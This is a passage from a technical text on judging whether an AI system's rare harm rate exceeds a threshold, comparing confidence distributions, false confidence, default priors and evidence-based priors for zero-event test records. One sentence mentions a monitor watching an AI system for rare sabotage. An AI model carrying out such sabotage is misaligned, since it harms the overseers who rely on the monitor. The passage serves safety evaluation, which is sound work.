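- median = √(0.0025% × 0.556%) ≈ 0.037%
- spread on the log scale = ln(0.556/0.0025) / 3.92 ≈ 1.38
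- distance from the median to the threshold = ln(0.1/0.037) / 1.38 ≈ 0.72 standard deviations

A normal distribution has 24% of its probability beyond that point, so the shortcut gives an exceedance probability of 0.24. The bracket, which treats the same data as a binomial count, starts at 0.37, so the shortcut makes the system look safer than any value in the bracket would.

The error comes from the shape of the interval. Its lower end is one-fortieth of the estimated rate of 0.1%, while its upper end is only 5.6 times the estimate. A log-normal curve is symmetric on the logarithmic scale, so its median falls halfway between the ends on that scale, at little more than a third of the estimate. More data reduce the error but don't quickly remove it. For 10 events in 10,000 tests, the fitted curve gives a probability of 0.43, which is still below the bracket of 0.46 to 0.58. The shortcut can't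 be used at all when there are no events, because the interval then starts at zero and no log-normal curve has a lower end of zero.

### Are these numbers probabilities?

The upper end of the bracket is the chance of seeing the observed number of events or fewer if the harm rate were exactly t. It is a p-value for the hypothesis that the system's harm rate is at or above the threshold t. Using a confidence distribution means interpreting this p-value as confidence that the hypothesis is true, and statisticians disagree about whether that is legitimate.

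Xie and Singh (2013), in *Confidence Distribution, the Frequentist Distribution Estimator of a Parameter*, reviewed the case for confidence distributions, which they treat as estimators. A point estimate uses one number calculated from the sample, an interval uses two, and a confidence distribution uses a whole curve. Singh and Xie (2012) argue that the curve is no different in kind from the other two. The harm rate itself is fixed, and Singh and colleagues state that a confidence distribution is "not a distribution on θ", where θ is the unknown quantity. On this reading, 0.368 summarizes what the test found and should not be used to set betting odds.

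Schweder and Hjort go further, writing in a passage Rickert quotes that confidence distributions represent epistemic probability (probability that describes knowledge) and that this probability derives from the chance variation in the statistical model. So even the method's supporters disagree about what the number is.

Christian Robert, a Bayesian statistician, commented on Xie and Singh's review before it appeared in print. In *Comments on "Confidence distribution, the frequentist distribution estimator of a parameter"*, Robert (2012) objected that recovering intervals and p-values from a curve built out of intervals is hardly surprising. He also argued that if a confidence distribution matches some Bayesian posterior, it would be better to choose and defend the prior openly, and that if it matches none, it is incoherent as a probability. His final objection was that the method reinterprets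 "the interval contains the true value with probability 95%", a statement about the procedure for constructing intervals, as "the true value lies in this particular interval with probability 95%".

For counts of harmful events, the upper distribution, Beta(k + 1, n − k), is what Bayes' rule gives for a prior proportional to 1/(1 − p), which is almost flat for small rates. The lower distribution, Beta(k, n − k + 1), corresponds to a prior proportional to 1/p, which is heavily concentrated near zero. Anyone who presents 0.368 as the probability that a system exceeds its threshold has therefore implicitly adopted a nearly flat prior, and Robert is right that they should say so. Presenting it as a confidence level requires no prior, but the figure then describes how often the method errs.

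### False confidence and the satellite case

Michael Balch, Ryan Martin and Scott Ferson raised a different objection, which applies to both posteriors and confidence distributions. It arose from the problem of deciding whether a satellite should maneuver to avoid a collision.

Operators estimate the paths of two objects from noisy tracking data, and calculate the probability that the objects will pass close enough to collide. As Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, explain, worse data beyond a certain point make this probability smaller. Poor tracking spreads the probability over a large region of space, and the zone in which the objects would collide is only a small part of it. In their simplified model, the largest collision probability that anyone can compute is

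1 − e^(−R²/2S²)

where R is the combined radius of the two objects and S is the standard deviation of the estimated distance in each direction. If S is ten times R, which is common, the maximum is 0.5%. An operator will then always be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe, even when the data point to a direct hit.

A team at NASA compensates for this by treating any collision probability above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated that the team would flag 91% of head-on collisions when S is ten times R, 65% when it is twenty times R, and none when it is more than about 34 times R. For two objects with a combined radius of five meters, the operator cannot detect the collision until the uncertainty falls below 170 meters.

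They call this *false confidence* and attribute it to the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its opposite must add up to 1. An analyst with too little data to assign a high probability to a collision must therefore assign a high probability to a miss. Their false confidence theorem states that, for every true value of the unknown quantity, there is a false claim to which the method will assign at least 99% belief in at least 99% of samples. The same holds for any other percentages below 100%. The theorem covers posteriors and confidence distributions that have an ordinary smooth density.

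The proof uses a very narrow range around the true value. The claim that the true value lies outside this range is false, but it gets nearly all the probability because the range contains almost none. For example, if a system's harm rate is exactly 0.1%, the claim that the rate is not between 0.0999% and 0.1001% is false. Under a uniform prior, that claim still has a posterior probability of more than 99.9% after 1,000 tests, however many of them result in harm.

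No safety team would want to test that claim, and many statisticians have dismissed the theorem because its proof relies on such claims. The review *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) replies that false confidence also affects innocent-looking claims, and that a narrow hypothesis can be true. The satellite case supports this, since the claim operators care about is "the satellites will miss each other". Safety testers need to know whether "the harm rate is below the threshold" is similarly vulnerable.

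### Which claims are affected

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, showed that confidence distributions can solve the satellite problem. They simulated two satellites that would barely collide, with a true distance of 1.99 and a collision limit of 2.00, and drew 100,000 sets of measurements at each of several noise levels. As the noise increased, the Bayesian probability of a miss, calculated with flat priors, rose. The confidence distribution gave a miss more than 95% confidence in only 5% of the datasets. In one example, with a measured distance of 5.00 and a standard deviation of 2.50, the confidence distribution gave a collision 22% confidence, while the Bayesian probability was just under 5%.

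The difference comes from how they constructed the distribution. The Bayesian analysis started with a distribution for each coordinate and derived the distribution of the distance from those. Cunen and colleagues built a confidence distribution for the distance directly, from how the measured distance varies between samples.

They concluded that confidence distributions are free of false confidence. Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) disagreed in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* and gave a counterexample. If the true distance is 2, the claim "the distance is either at most 1.5 or at least 2.5" is false, but the confidence distribution tends to assign it high confidence. They added that two-beta boxes for binomial rates have the same weakness for some claims. But they accepted that confidence distributions are reliable for one-sided claims, and that a satellite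 operator cares only about a one-sided claim.

Lee and Lee (2023), in *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution*, defended the method on the same ground. If the satellites are going to collide, the chance that the confidence distribution assigns 95% or more confidence to a miss is at most 5%. They saw no need for the method to protect against every possible false claim.

Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, studied normally distributed data and found false confidence in claims that the unknown quantity lies outside a convex region, such as a disc or a cube. "The satellites will miss" is such a claim, because the collision zone is a disc. If the true value is on the edge of the disc, random errors push the estimate outward more often than inward, which favors the false claim. In one two-dimensional example, a false claim of this type always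 had a posterior probability above 0.6.

Martin (2023), in *Fiducial inference viewed through a possibility-theoretic inferential model lens*, proved that one-sided claims about a single quantity avoid false confidence in a class of models with a certain symmetry, such as measurements whose distribution keeps its shape when its center moves. Counts of rare events don't belong to that class, so the proof doesn't establish that one-sided claims about harm rates avoid false confidence. A harm rate also can't be below zero, and Martin showed that a known boundary of this kind can cause false confidence even for one-sided claims.

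A tester can check the claim "p is at most t" directly, using the same reasoning as the 95% upper limit. Suppose the tester declares a system to be below its threshold only when the upper end of the bracket, P(X ≤ k | t), is 5% or less. A system at or above the threshold produces a count that low at most 5% of the time, for any sample size and any threshold. Judging the claim by the upper end therefore avoids false confidence.

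The uniform prior gives almost exactly the same protection. With no harmful events, the upper end falls to 5% after 2,995 tests, and the uniform-prior posterior does so after 2,994. A system just above the threshold would get through 2,994 tests without a harmful event 5.001% of the time.

Other figures from the same data don't protect the tester in this way. The half-corrected figure falls to 5% after 2,302 clean tests, but a system just above the threshold would pass that many tests 10% of the time. The lower end is zero after a single harmless test, so anyone relying on it would declare almost any system safe. A one-sided figure therefore doesn't always protect a claim, because the choice of distribution also matters.

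The lower end is the cautious choice for showing that a system is above its threshold. It first reaches 95% when 1,000 tests produce four events. The upper end reaches 95% with three events, a result that a system exactly at the threshold would produce 8% of the time.

### Combining several harm rates

False confidence returns when testers combine one-sided results for several kinds of harm. Suppose graders check the same 1,000 conversations for ten kinds of harm and find none. Under a uniform prior, each kind has a 37% probability of exceeding 0.1%. If the ten rates are treated as independent, the probability that at least one exceeds 0.1% is 1 − 0.633¹⁰, or 99%. A perfectly harmless system would get this 99% every time. Martin warns about this kind of claim, that the true rates lie outside a particular region, which here is the ten-dimensional cube where all ten rates are within the limit.

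*Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) describes in general terms how the small probabilities that the data leave on many false hypotheses can add up to a large one. The same effect that made a dangerous situation look safe in the satellite case makes a safe system look dangerous here.

If the limit applies to harm of any kind, the remedy that worked for the satellites also works here: count the conversations that contain any of the ten harms. That count is 0 in 1,000, so the upper end of the bracket is 0.37 again. Adding up ten separate distributions would instead make it practically certain that the total is above 0.1%.

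Martin and his coauthors prefer to give up ordinary probability and assign each claim two numbers instead. A claim's *plausibility* is that of the best explanation of the data that is consistent with the claim, and its *support* is 1 minus the plausibility of the opposite claim. Because neither number is a sum of many small probabilities, false claims can't accumulate support in this way.

Lee and Lee object that this protection has a serious drawback, since a true claim can often receive no support. In their satellite example, when the satellites are just close enough to collide, the support for a collision is zero half of the time. The running example shows the same weakness. After a clean record, Martin's formula gives the claim "the harm rate is above 0.1%" a support of 0 and a plausibility of 0.45, which is comparable to the bracket of 0 to 0.37. After one event in 1,000 tests, the best-fitting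 harm rate is exactly 0.1%, so the support is 0 and the plausibility is 1, which rules nothing out. The bracket for the same result is wide, but it excludes probabilities below 0.37 and above 0.74.

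## Default priors when few or no events are seen

After 1,000 tests without a harmful event, the confidence bracket for a threshold of 0.1% runs from 0 to 0.37. An analyst who wants a single number has to choose a prior. Analysts with no other evidence about the system usually choose a *default prior*, which statisticians designed to represent ignorance, or at least to add as little as possible to the data. Of the several in common use, three give exceedance probabilities that differ by a factor of almost four when no events are seen, and another gives no answer.

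### One record, several answers

Most default priors for a binomial rate are symmetric beta distributions, Beta(a, a). A smaller a puts more probability near 0 and 1. The uniform (Bayes–Laplace) prior has a = 1, and the Jeffreys prior has a = ½. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, proposed a = ⅓. The Haldane prior is the limiting case a = 0.

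After n clean tests, the posterior is Beta(a, n + a). When p is small, its upper tail is very close to

P(p > t) ≈ (1/Γ(a)) · ∫ xᵃ⁻¹ e⁻ˣ dx, with x running from nt to infinity

Here x is the expected number of events in n tests, and the gamma function Γ(a) makes the total probability 1. In the running example nt = 1, and the formula gives 0.368 for the uniform prior (the exact value is 0.367), 0.157 for Jeffreys and 0.096 for Kerman. Under the Haldane prior, the posterior would be proportional to (1 − p)⁹⁹⁹/p. The area under that curve is infinite because 1/p grows too fast near zero, so no rescaling can bring the total to 1.

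The table also includes two log-uniform priors and a maximum-entropy prior, all explained below. Its second column gives the probability, before any test, that the harm rate is below 0.1%. The other columns give the exceedance probability for t = 0.1%.

| Prior | Below 0.1% beforehand | 0 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 in 1,000 | 5 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.1% | 0.367 | 0.735 | 0.999 | 0.62 |
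| Jeffreys | 2.0% | 0.157 | 0.572 | 0.999 | 0.53 |
| Kerman | 5.7% | 0.096 | 0.508 | 0.998 | 0.50 |
| Haldane | undefined | no posterior | 0.368 | 0.996 | 0.44 |
| Log-uniform, floor 10⁻⁶ | 50% | 0.035 | 0.368 | 0.996 | 0.44 |
| Log-uniform, floor 10⁻⁹ | 67% | 0.017 | 0.368 | 0.996 | 0.44 |
| Maximum entropy | 63% (for 1,000 tests) | 0.135 | 0.406 | 0.983 | 0.07 |

The four beta priors almost agree after five events in 1,000 tests, partly because a system at the threshold would normally produce far fewer events. Comparing the priors when the observed rate equals the threshold is more informative. The exceedance probabilities then range from 0.37 to 0.74 after one event in 1,000 tests, from 0.44 to 0.62 after five events in 5,000, and from 0.49 to 0.53 after 100 events in 100,000.

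More events, rather than more tests, close the gap between priors. *Bayesian Posteriors For Arbitrarily Rare Events* (2016) proves that, for a wide class of priors, the posterior settles near the true rate once the expected number of events is large enough, however rare the event is. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) describes the opposite case, in which the true rate is about 1/n or lower and the prior can strongly influence the result. Many analysts never notice the problem because their data contain enough events. In *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (2025), for example, where the count reached 44 out of 100, the uniform and Jeffreys priors gave similar results.

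Further clean tests lower every exceedance probability but increase the ratio between the largest and the smallest. After 3,000 clean tests, the probability is 0.050 under the uniform prior, 0.014 under Jeffreys and 0.008 under Kerman, so the largest is more than six times the smallest. If a system passes when its exceedance probability is 5% or less, it needs 2,994 clean tests under the uniform prior, 1,920 under Jeffreys and 1,473 under Kerman. A developer who can choose the prior after testing can therefore cut the required number of tests by about half.

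### Why priors for ignorance disagree

Each of these priors is flat on a different scale. As *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) explains, the uniform prior is flat in the rate itself, the Haldane prior is flat in the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and the Jeffreys prior is flat in an arcsine transform of the rate. Someone who knows nothing about the rate also knows nothing about its log-odds, but a distribution can't be flat in both.

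For rare harms, the choice of scale matters a lot. A uniform prior from 0 to 1 gives only a 0.1% chance that the harm rate is below 0.1%, and a 50% chance that it is above 50%. It also makes every count of harmful events from 0 to n equally likely in n tests, as *BDA3 Chapter 2 Exercise 5* derives, so the chance of seeing no harmful events in 1,000 tests is 1 in 1,001. That chance is about 1 in 56 under the Jeffreys prior and about 1 in 20 under Kerman's. Few developers would run such a test if they thought a clean result was as unlikely as the uniform prior implies.

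A natural alternative is to make each factor of ten equally likely, so that a rate between 0.01% and 0.1% has the same probability as one between 1% and 10%. This is the *log-uniform* prior, with a density proportional to 1/p. It needs a lower cut-off, because there are infinitely many factors of ten between any positive rate and zero. With a floor of 10⁻⁶, the prior covers six factors of ten up to 1, three of them below the threshold. After a clean record, the exceedance probability is

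∫ (e⁻ˣ/x) dx from 1 to infinity, divided by the same integral from 0.001 to infinity

which is 0.219/6.33, or 0.035. (The lower limit 0.001 is the number of events that the floor rate would produce in 1,000 tests.) Lowering the floor to 10⁻⁹ leaves the numerator unchanged but raises the denominator to 13.2, and the answer falls to 0.017. With a floor of 10⁻⁴ it would be 0.12. A thousand clean tests carry almost no information about whether the rate is one in a million or one in a billion, so the data can't correct a badly chosen floor.

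A single event removes this difficulty because it contributes a factor of p to the likelihood, which cancels the 1/p in the prior. The exceedance probability is then 0.368 whether the floor is 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹.

Some statisticians give a rate of exactly zero its own share of the prior. According to *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023), Haldane worked out such a rule, and Jeffreys followed in 1933 with a version that gave a third of the prior to a rate of zero, a third to a rate of one and a third to all the rates in between. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2024) returned to the idea in *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference*, for data in which every result is the same.

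In the running example, suppose an analyst gives a harm rate of exactly zero a 1% chance and spreads the other 99% uniformly. A clean record is certain if the rate is zero, but has a probability of only 1 in 1,001 under the uniform part of the prior. The clean record therefore raises the chance of a zero rate from 1% to 91%, and the exceedance probability drops from 0.367 to 0.033. If the initial chance is 50%, the exceedance probability drops to 0.0004. This kind of prior makes sense if there is a reason to think the harm may be impossible, for instance because the system has no access to the tool that would cause it. Without such a reason, the initial chance is a guess, and it largely determines the result.

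### Arguments for the uniform prior

The uniform prior goes back to Thomas Bayes, who argued that it was the right choice for someone with no prior knowledge. His paper appeared in 1763, after his death. According to *Reference prior for the binomial likelihood*, Bayes seems to have had doubts about this argument, which may partly explain why the paper did not appear sooner.

The uniform prior's most persistent modern defenders are Frank Tuyl, Richard Gerlach and Kerrie Mengersen, who examined the case of zero events in *A Comparison of Bayes–Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (2008). Kerman reports that they criticized beta priors with a parameter below 1, especially one close to 0, because the posterior depends too much on information in the prior. For example, under an extreme Beta(0.01, 0.01) prior, a single harmless test gives a 93% probability that the harm rate is below 0.1%. This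 happens because almost all of the prior's weight is near 0 and 1, and one harmless result rules out the upper end.

This is a good reason to reject the Haldane prior and its close relatives, but a weaker reason to reject the others. After one harmless test, the probability of a rate below 0.1% is 4% under the Jeffreys prior and 11% under Kerman's. The uniform prior also adds information, which shifts estimates toward higher rates.

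*The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) gives a second argument for the uniform prior. Among the common default priors, only the uniform prior and one by the economist Arnold Zellner, which is almost flat near zero, lead to the rule of three. This matters for safety decisions because, if a system passes at an exceedance probability of 5%, a system whose true harm rate is exactly at the threshold has about a 5% chance of passing under the uniform prior, as noted earlier, compared with 15% under the Jeffreys prior and 23% under Kerman's. *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model* (Tuyl, 2017) extends the defense of the uniform prior to data with several categories, some of them empty.

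Breitung and Maes prefer the uniform prior for a weaker reason, which is that its intervals have exactly the stated coverage on average and the shortest average length. But they take these averages over harm rates spread uniformly from 0 to 1, which is the prior they are defending. As Kerman points out, any prior gives exactly the stated coverage on average if the true rates come from that same prior. Harm rates below 0.1% also get only one-thousandth of the weight in these averages.

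The uniform prior is therefore useful mainly as a control on errors, and it is hard to defend as a description of what someone believes about a carefully built system. Quigley and Revie call estimates based on it unduly pessimistic because it pulls them toward its mean of ½. The prior adds only two imaginary tests to the 1,000 real ones, but one of the two is a harmful event, and the real tests produced none.

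### Arguments for the Jeffreys prior

Jeffreys wanted a rule that would give the same prior however the rate is expressed. His rule sets the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish neighboring parameter values. For a binomial rate p, the information from n tests is n/(p(1 − p)), so the prior density is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). An analyst who applies the rule to the log-odds and converts the result back to rates gets the same prior.

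Jeffreys's rule solves the problem of choosing a scale, but consistency across scales doesn't make the resulting probability correct, and other consistency requirements can give different priors. For events that arrive over time, one can require that the prior not depend on whether the analyst measures time in hours or days. The physicist Edwin Jaynes showed that this requirement leads to a density proportional to 1/rate, which gives no proper posterior when the count is zero. Jeffreys's rule gives a density proportional to 1/√rate for the same problem.

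Jeffreys came to treat priors as conventions that scientists could settle by international agreement, as they do units of measurement. He did not regard any of these priors as the only correct way to express ignorance. Kass and Wasserman trace this change in his thinking in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, and note that he used a flat prior for testing a hypothesis about a binomial probability.

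Many practitioners use the Jeffreys prior by convention. The CBU statistics Wiki's *Choice of coefficients for a beta distribution (prior for binomial distribution)*, a guide from a Cambridge research unit, recommends it as the uninformative prior. Its intervals also have good two-sided coverage at most rates. But this good coverage doesn't extend to the upper limit when no events are seen. In that case even Brown and colleagues, who recommend the Jeffreys interval, replace its upper limit with the Clopper–Pearson one.

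Kerman describes the opposite problem for the uniform prior. Its two-sided 95% interval never includes a true rate below about 0.025/n, or 0.0025% for 1,000 tests, because the interval's lower end is above that even when no events are seen. Someone who counts errors in both directions could cite this in favor of the Jeffreys prior. It matters little for a safety threshold, since these errors all overstate the harm.

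### Kerman's neutrality criterion

Kerman proposes that a default prior should put about half of the posterior probability on each side of the observed rate, and shows that Beta(⅓, ⅓) does so for practically every sample size and count. With one event in 40 tests, the probability that the true rate is above the observed one is 0.508. With five or more events and at least one harmless result, it is between 0.499 and 0.501. After one event in a large number of tests, the uniform prior gives a probability of 74% and the Haldane prior gives 37%, so neither seems neutral.

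The criterion has an advantage over flatness because it does not depend on the scale. Converting rates to log-odds changes the median and the observed rate in the same way, so a prior that is neutral for rates is also neutral for log-odds. In the running example, one event in 1,000 makes the observed rate equal to the threshold, so an exceedance probability near one-half is sensible.

But the criterion can't be applied when no events are seen, because the observed rate is then zero and no posterior can put half of its probability below zero. Kerman acknowledges this and calls the posterior quantiles "essentially arbitrary" in this case unless one treats the prior as informative. The fallback is an intuition that, after n tests without an event, the probability of a rate below 1/n should be closer to 1 than to 0.5. Kerman's prior gives a probability of 0.904, and the uniform prior gives 0.632.

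The threshold in the running example is 1/n, so anyone who shares the intuition already believes that the exceedance probability is below 0.25 and can't use the intuition as evidence for the prior that produces 0.096. The intuition also doesn't single out Kerman's prior, because the Jeffreys prior satisfies it too, with a probability of 0.843 that the rate is below 1/n.

### The Strathclyde estimator

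John Quigley and Matthew Revie, of the University of Strathclyde, use a *minimax* rule instead of a prior. The rule chooses the estimate whose worst-case expected squared error is smallest. Applied directly to the harm rate, it works badly for rare events, giving an estimate of 1.5% after 1,000 tests with no events. They therefore apply the rule to the probability that a repeat of the test would produce no more events than the original did.

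For large samples, they show that the minimax estimate of this probability approaches ⅔. A rough calculation explains why. If the true harm rate is zero, the probability is 1 and an estimate F has squared error (1 − F)². If the rate is high enough to produce many events, the probability varies almost uniformly between 0 and 1 across samples, and the expected squared error is 1/12 + (F − ½)². The two errors are equal at F = ⅔, and moving F in either direction makes one of them larger.

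The last step is to find the harm rate at which a clean record has a probability of ⅔:

(1 − p)ⁿ = ⅔, so p ≈ 0.405/n, or roughly 1/(2.5n)

For 1,000 tests with no events, the estimate is 0.04%, about 1 in 2,500. The same method gives an estimate close to the observed share when there are events, so an analyst doesn't need a special rule for zero events. This is an advantage over the ad hoc fixes that Quigley and Revie criticize.

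The estimator doesn't produce an exceedance probability, however, and comparing its estimate with a threshold can be misleading. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, give the example of a hospital that changed its treatment of sepsis. Nationally, 1 in 100 cases ended in a preventable death, and after the change the hospital had none in 50 patients. The estimator gives a risk of 0.8%, which they take as a sign that the change reduced the risk. But if the risk had stayed at 1%, the hospital would still have had a 61% chance of seeing no preventable deaths in 50 patients.

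The same thing happens with a safety threshold of 0.1%. The estimate falls below the threshold after 406 clean tests, but because of the ⅔ in the formula, a system exactly at the threshold would complete that many tests without an event two-thirds of the time. Squared error penalizes underestimates and overestimates of the same size equally, which may suit a comparison of costs but doesn't suit a limit that a system must not exceed.

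### The maximum-entropy prior

In *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, Semkow (2023) considers a radiation detector that records no counts and recommends the prior with the greatest *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, among those with a given mean. For a rate that can't be negative, this is an exponential distribution. Semkow sets its mean to one event per measurement, so if the measurement is a set of 1,000 tests, the prior mean is 0.1% per test.

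The resulting posterior is the same as a uniform prior would give after 2,000 clean tests instead of 1,000. The exceedance probability is therefore e⁻², or 0.135. The 95% upper limit is 1.5 events per 1,000 tests, compared with 3.0 for the uniform prior and 1.9 for the Jeffreys prior.

Semkow ranks the priors by the bias and expected squared error of their estimates, and the maximum-entropy prior comes out best. The calculation assumes the true rate equals the observed rate of zero, which favors any prior that lowers the estimate. By that standard the best estimate would be zero, which Semkow rejects. The result doesn't depend entirely on this assumption, because the maximum-entropy prior's estimate of the mean still has the lowest expected squared error as long as the true rate would produce fewer than five events per measurement. But its error is low partly because it underestimates high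 rates. If the true rate is 0.3%, its average estimate from 1,000 tests is 0.2%, while the uniform prior's is 0.4%.

A more serious problem is that the prior depends on how the tester divides up the record, even though the division doesn't change the system. If the tester treats 1,000 clean tests as one measurement, the prior adds the equivalent of another 1,000 clean tests. If the tester treats them as ten measurements of 100, Semkow's formula adds only 100, and the exceedance probability rises from 0.135 to 0.33. With 1,000 measurements of one test each, it is 0.37, the same as for the uniform prior.

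When the whole record counts as one measurement, the prior's weight also grows with the number of tests, so more data never outweigh it. For example, five events in 5,000 tests match the threshold exactly, but the prior adds 5,000 imaginary tests without events, which lowers the exceedance probability to the 0.07 in the table's last column. Semkow recommends this prior for zero counts, and it is unsuitable for a record that contains events.

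### What a default prior is good for

None of these arguments establishes a correct default prior for when no events are seen. Kass and Wasserman warn that trusting any default solution is dangerous when the sample is small relative to what is being estimated. Even a thousand tests is a small sample for a harm rate near 0.1%, because only about one event is expected.

The exceedance probability can also fall outside the range that the default priors give. In the earlier example of two laboratories, the chance that a system with a clean record had a harm rate above 0.1% was 0.08% at one laboratory and 42% at the other, while the three usable beta priors give 9.6% to 36.7%. Evidence about similar systems can change the answer more than any choice among defaults, so anyone who has such evidence should use it.

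Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that upper limits and default priors chosen for caution may lead to poor predictions or decisions. The uniform prior had this problem when it gave a 99% probability that at least one of ten unobserved harms was above its limit.

Default priors still have two good uses. First, they can serve as a convention, in Jeffreys's sense, that makes results from different tests comparable. The uniform prior is the best convention for deciding whether a system passes, because it limits the chance of passing a bad one. Second, they can show whether the choice of prior matters. If two quite different defaults give nearly the same answer, the answer depends mainly on the data. Otherwise, the analyst needs more data or a prior they can justify.

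*Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) suggests asking an expert whether certain borderline priors are plausible, which is easier than asking for a complete prior. Suppose a system may go into use if the probability that its harm rate exceeds 0.1% is at most 20%. After 1,000 tests without harm, a symmetric beta prior meets this condition only if its parameter is below about 0.6. The borderline prior, with a parameter of 0.6, gives a 1.1% chance before testing that the harm rate is below 0.1%. The expert can then consider whether that 1.1% was reasonable for this system.

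When the count is zero, an analyst who relies on defaults should therefore choose at least two default priors before seeing the data and show the result under each. For the running example, the uniform and Jeffreys priors are a suitable pair, and they give exceedance probabilities of 0.37 and 0.16 respectively.

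## Priors built from evidence and worst-case priors

People usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how often an older version caused harm or how carefully the developers verified the parts that prevent harm. A default prior leaves this knowledge out, but an analyst can turn it into a complete prior. An analyst who doesn't trust a prior that detailed can instead state only the few beliefs that the evidence supports and calculate the highest exceedance probability compatible with them.

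### An informative prior for a clean record

Robert Winkler, James Smith and Dennis Fryback argue for complete priors in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. Their example, from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, is a contrast agent, which radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, twelve times the known risk of the standard agent.

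Winkler and his coauthors build a prior by setting the average risk at 0.15%, the same as for the old agent, and assuming a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. The beta distribution that fits both assumptions, Beta(0.042, 27.96), has the weight of only 28 imaginary patients. After the 167 real patients, the posterior mean is 0.022%, and the 95% point is 0.11% instead of 1.8%. When they vary the prior's weight from 1 to 5,000 imaginary patients while keeping its mean at 0.15%, the 95% point never rises above 0.4%.

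The two judgments seem modest, but the prior fitted to them implies much more. It gives an 89% chance that the new agent is safer than the old one, and an even chance that its risk is below about 1 in 700 million. These beliefs come from the shape of the beta distribution, whose first parameter is only 0.042, and not from the judgments themselves. The posterior probability that the new agent is riskier than the old one is 4%, but it was only 11% before there were any patient data. Anyone who fits a prior this way should check its median, as well as its mean and upper end, before seeing the data.

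In a letter printed in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, Browne pointed out that the smaller limits are available only to investigators willing to use a prior; others still need the confidence limit.

### When caution backfires

The three authors became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter tested positive in an experimental screening program for genetic metabolic disorders. She was the first baby to do so, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The probability that she had the disorder depended on how often the test gives false positives:

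P(disorder | positive) = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + P(no disorder) × false-positive rate)

The disorder affected about 1 in 250,000 babies, and the test detected 99.9% of cases. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/13,000, or 0.023%, for the false-positive rate. The probability that the baby had the disorder is below 2% at that limit, but would be 100% at the observed rate of zero.

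The authors chose a Beta(1, 999) prior for the false-positive rate, based on information about the test and conversations with medical experts. Its posterior mean after the 13,000 negatives is 1 in 14,000, which gives a 5.3% probability of the disorder, roughly three times the probability calculated from the upper limit. The upper limit was a cautious estimate of the test's false-positive rate, but using it made the baby's illness look less likely. A monitor that watches an AI system for rare sabotage poses the same problem, because overestimating its false-alarm rate makes a real alarm easier to dismiss.

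Winkler and his coauthors conclude that analysts should be "candid" rather than conservative and report the whole posterior. Their example counts against giving an upper limit to someone who will use it as an estimate in another calculation, but not against using the limit to decide whether a harm rate is below its threshold, where it errs in the intended direction.

### Learning from earlier versions

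A prior can come from test records of earlier systems as well as from expert judgment. Suppose the developer in the running example tested ten earlier versions of the system 10,000 times each and found 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 6, 9 and 14 harmful outputs. The average is 4, a harm rate of 0.04%.

If all ten versions had the same harm rate, the variance of the counts would be about 4 too, because the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean. The actual variance is 20. The remaining 16 reflects real differences between the versions, and it determines how widely the prior should spread. For small rates, the calculation runs:

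- a = mean² / extra variance = 4² / 16 = 1
- a + b = a / mean rate = 1 / 0.0004 = 2,500

The fitted prior is therefore Beta(1, 2499). Before any test of the new version, it gives an 8% probability that the harm rate exceeds 0.1%. After 1,000 tests without harm, the posterior is Beta(1, 3499) and the exceedance probability is 0.030, compared with 0.367 under the uniform prior. If one of the 1,000 tests produces harm, the exceedance probability is 0.14, compared with 0.735 under the uniform prior.

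Under this prior, the 100,000 tests of earlier versions are equivalent to only about 2,500 clean tests of the new version. Simply pooling all the tests would give 40 events in 101,000 and an exceedance probability below one in a billion. But pooling assumes that every version has the same harm rate, which is inconsistent with the counts.

The fit above is a simple *hierarchical model*. Each version has its own harm rate, drawn from a common distribution that describes what the developer's process tends to produce. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this structure to assess the reliability of language models on related types of task. Its beta prior has mean μ and strength ν, which would be 0.0004 and 2,500 in the example here. The model also places priors on μ and ν, so the result reflects uncertainty about the common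 distribution.

That uncertainty is considerable with only ten versions. If the developer leaves out the version with 14 harmful outputs, perhaps because engineers have since fixed the cause, the same fitting method gives an exceedance probability of 0.7% after a clean record, down from 3.0%.

Further tests of a developer's earlier systems would add little to confidence in its next one. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) studies this kind of evidence. In its simplest example, a process produces systems that either never fail or fail once in 1,000 uses. An assessor starts with a 5% doubt that at least 90% of the systems never fail. If ten earlier systems each complete 10,000 uses without failure, the doubt falls to 2.1%. A million failure-free uses of each would still leave it at 2.1%, because 10,000 are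 already enough to tell the two kinds apart. Fifty systems with 10,000 failure-free uses each would reduce it to 0.05%.

### When the new system is different

A prior built from earlier versions assumes that the new version is a typical product of the same process. That assumption may be false if the new version was trained by a new method or has access to new tools. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues observe in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that engineers have long used the records of older systems to assess new ones, but mostly for mechanical systems, and that software makes this harder.

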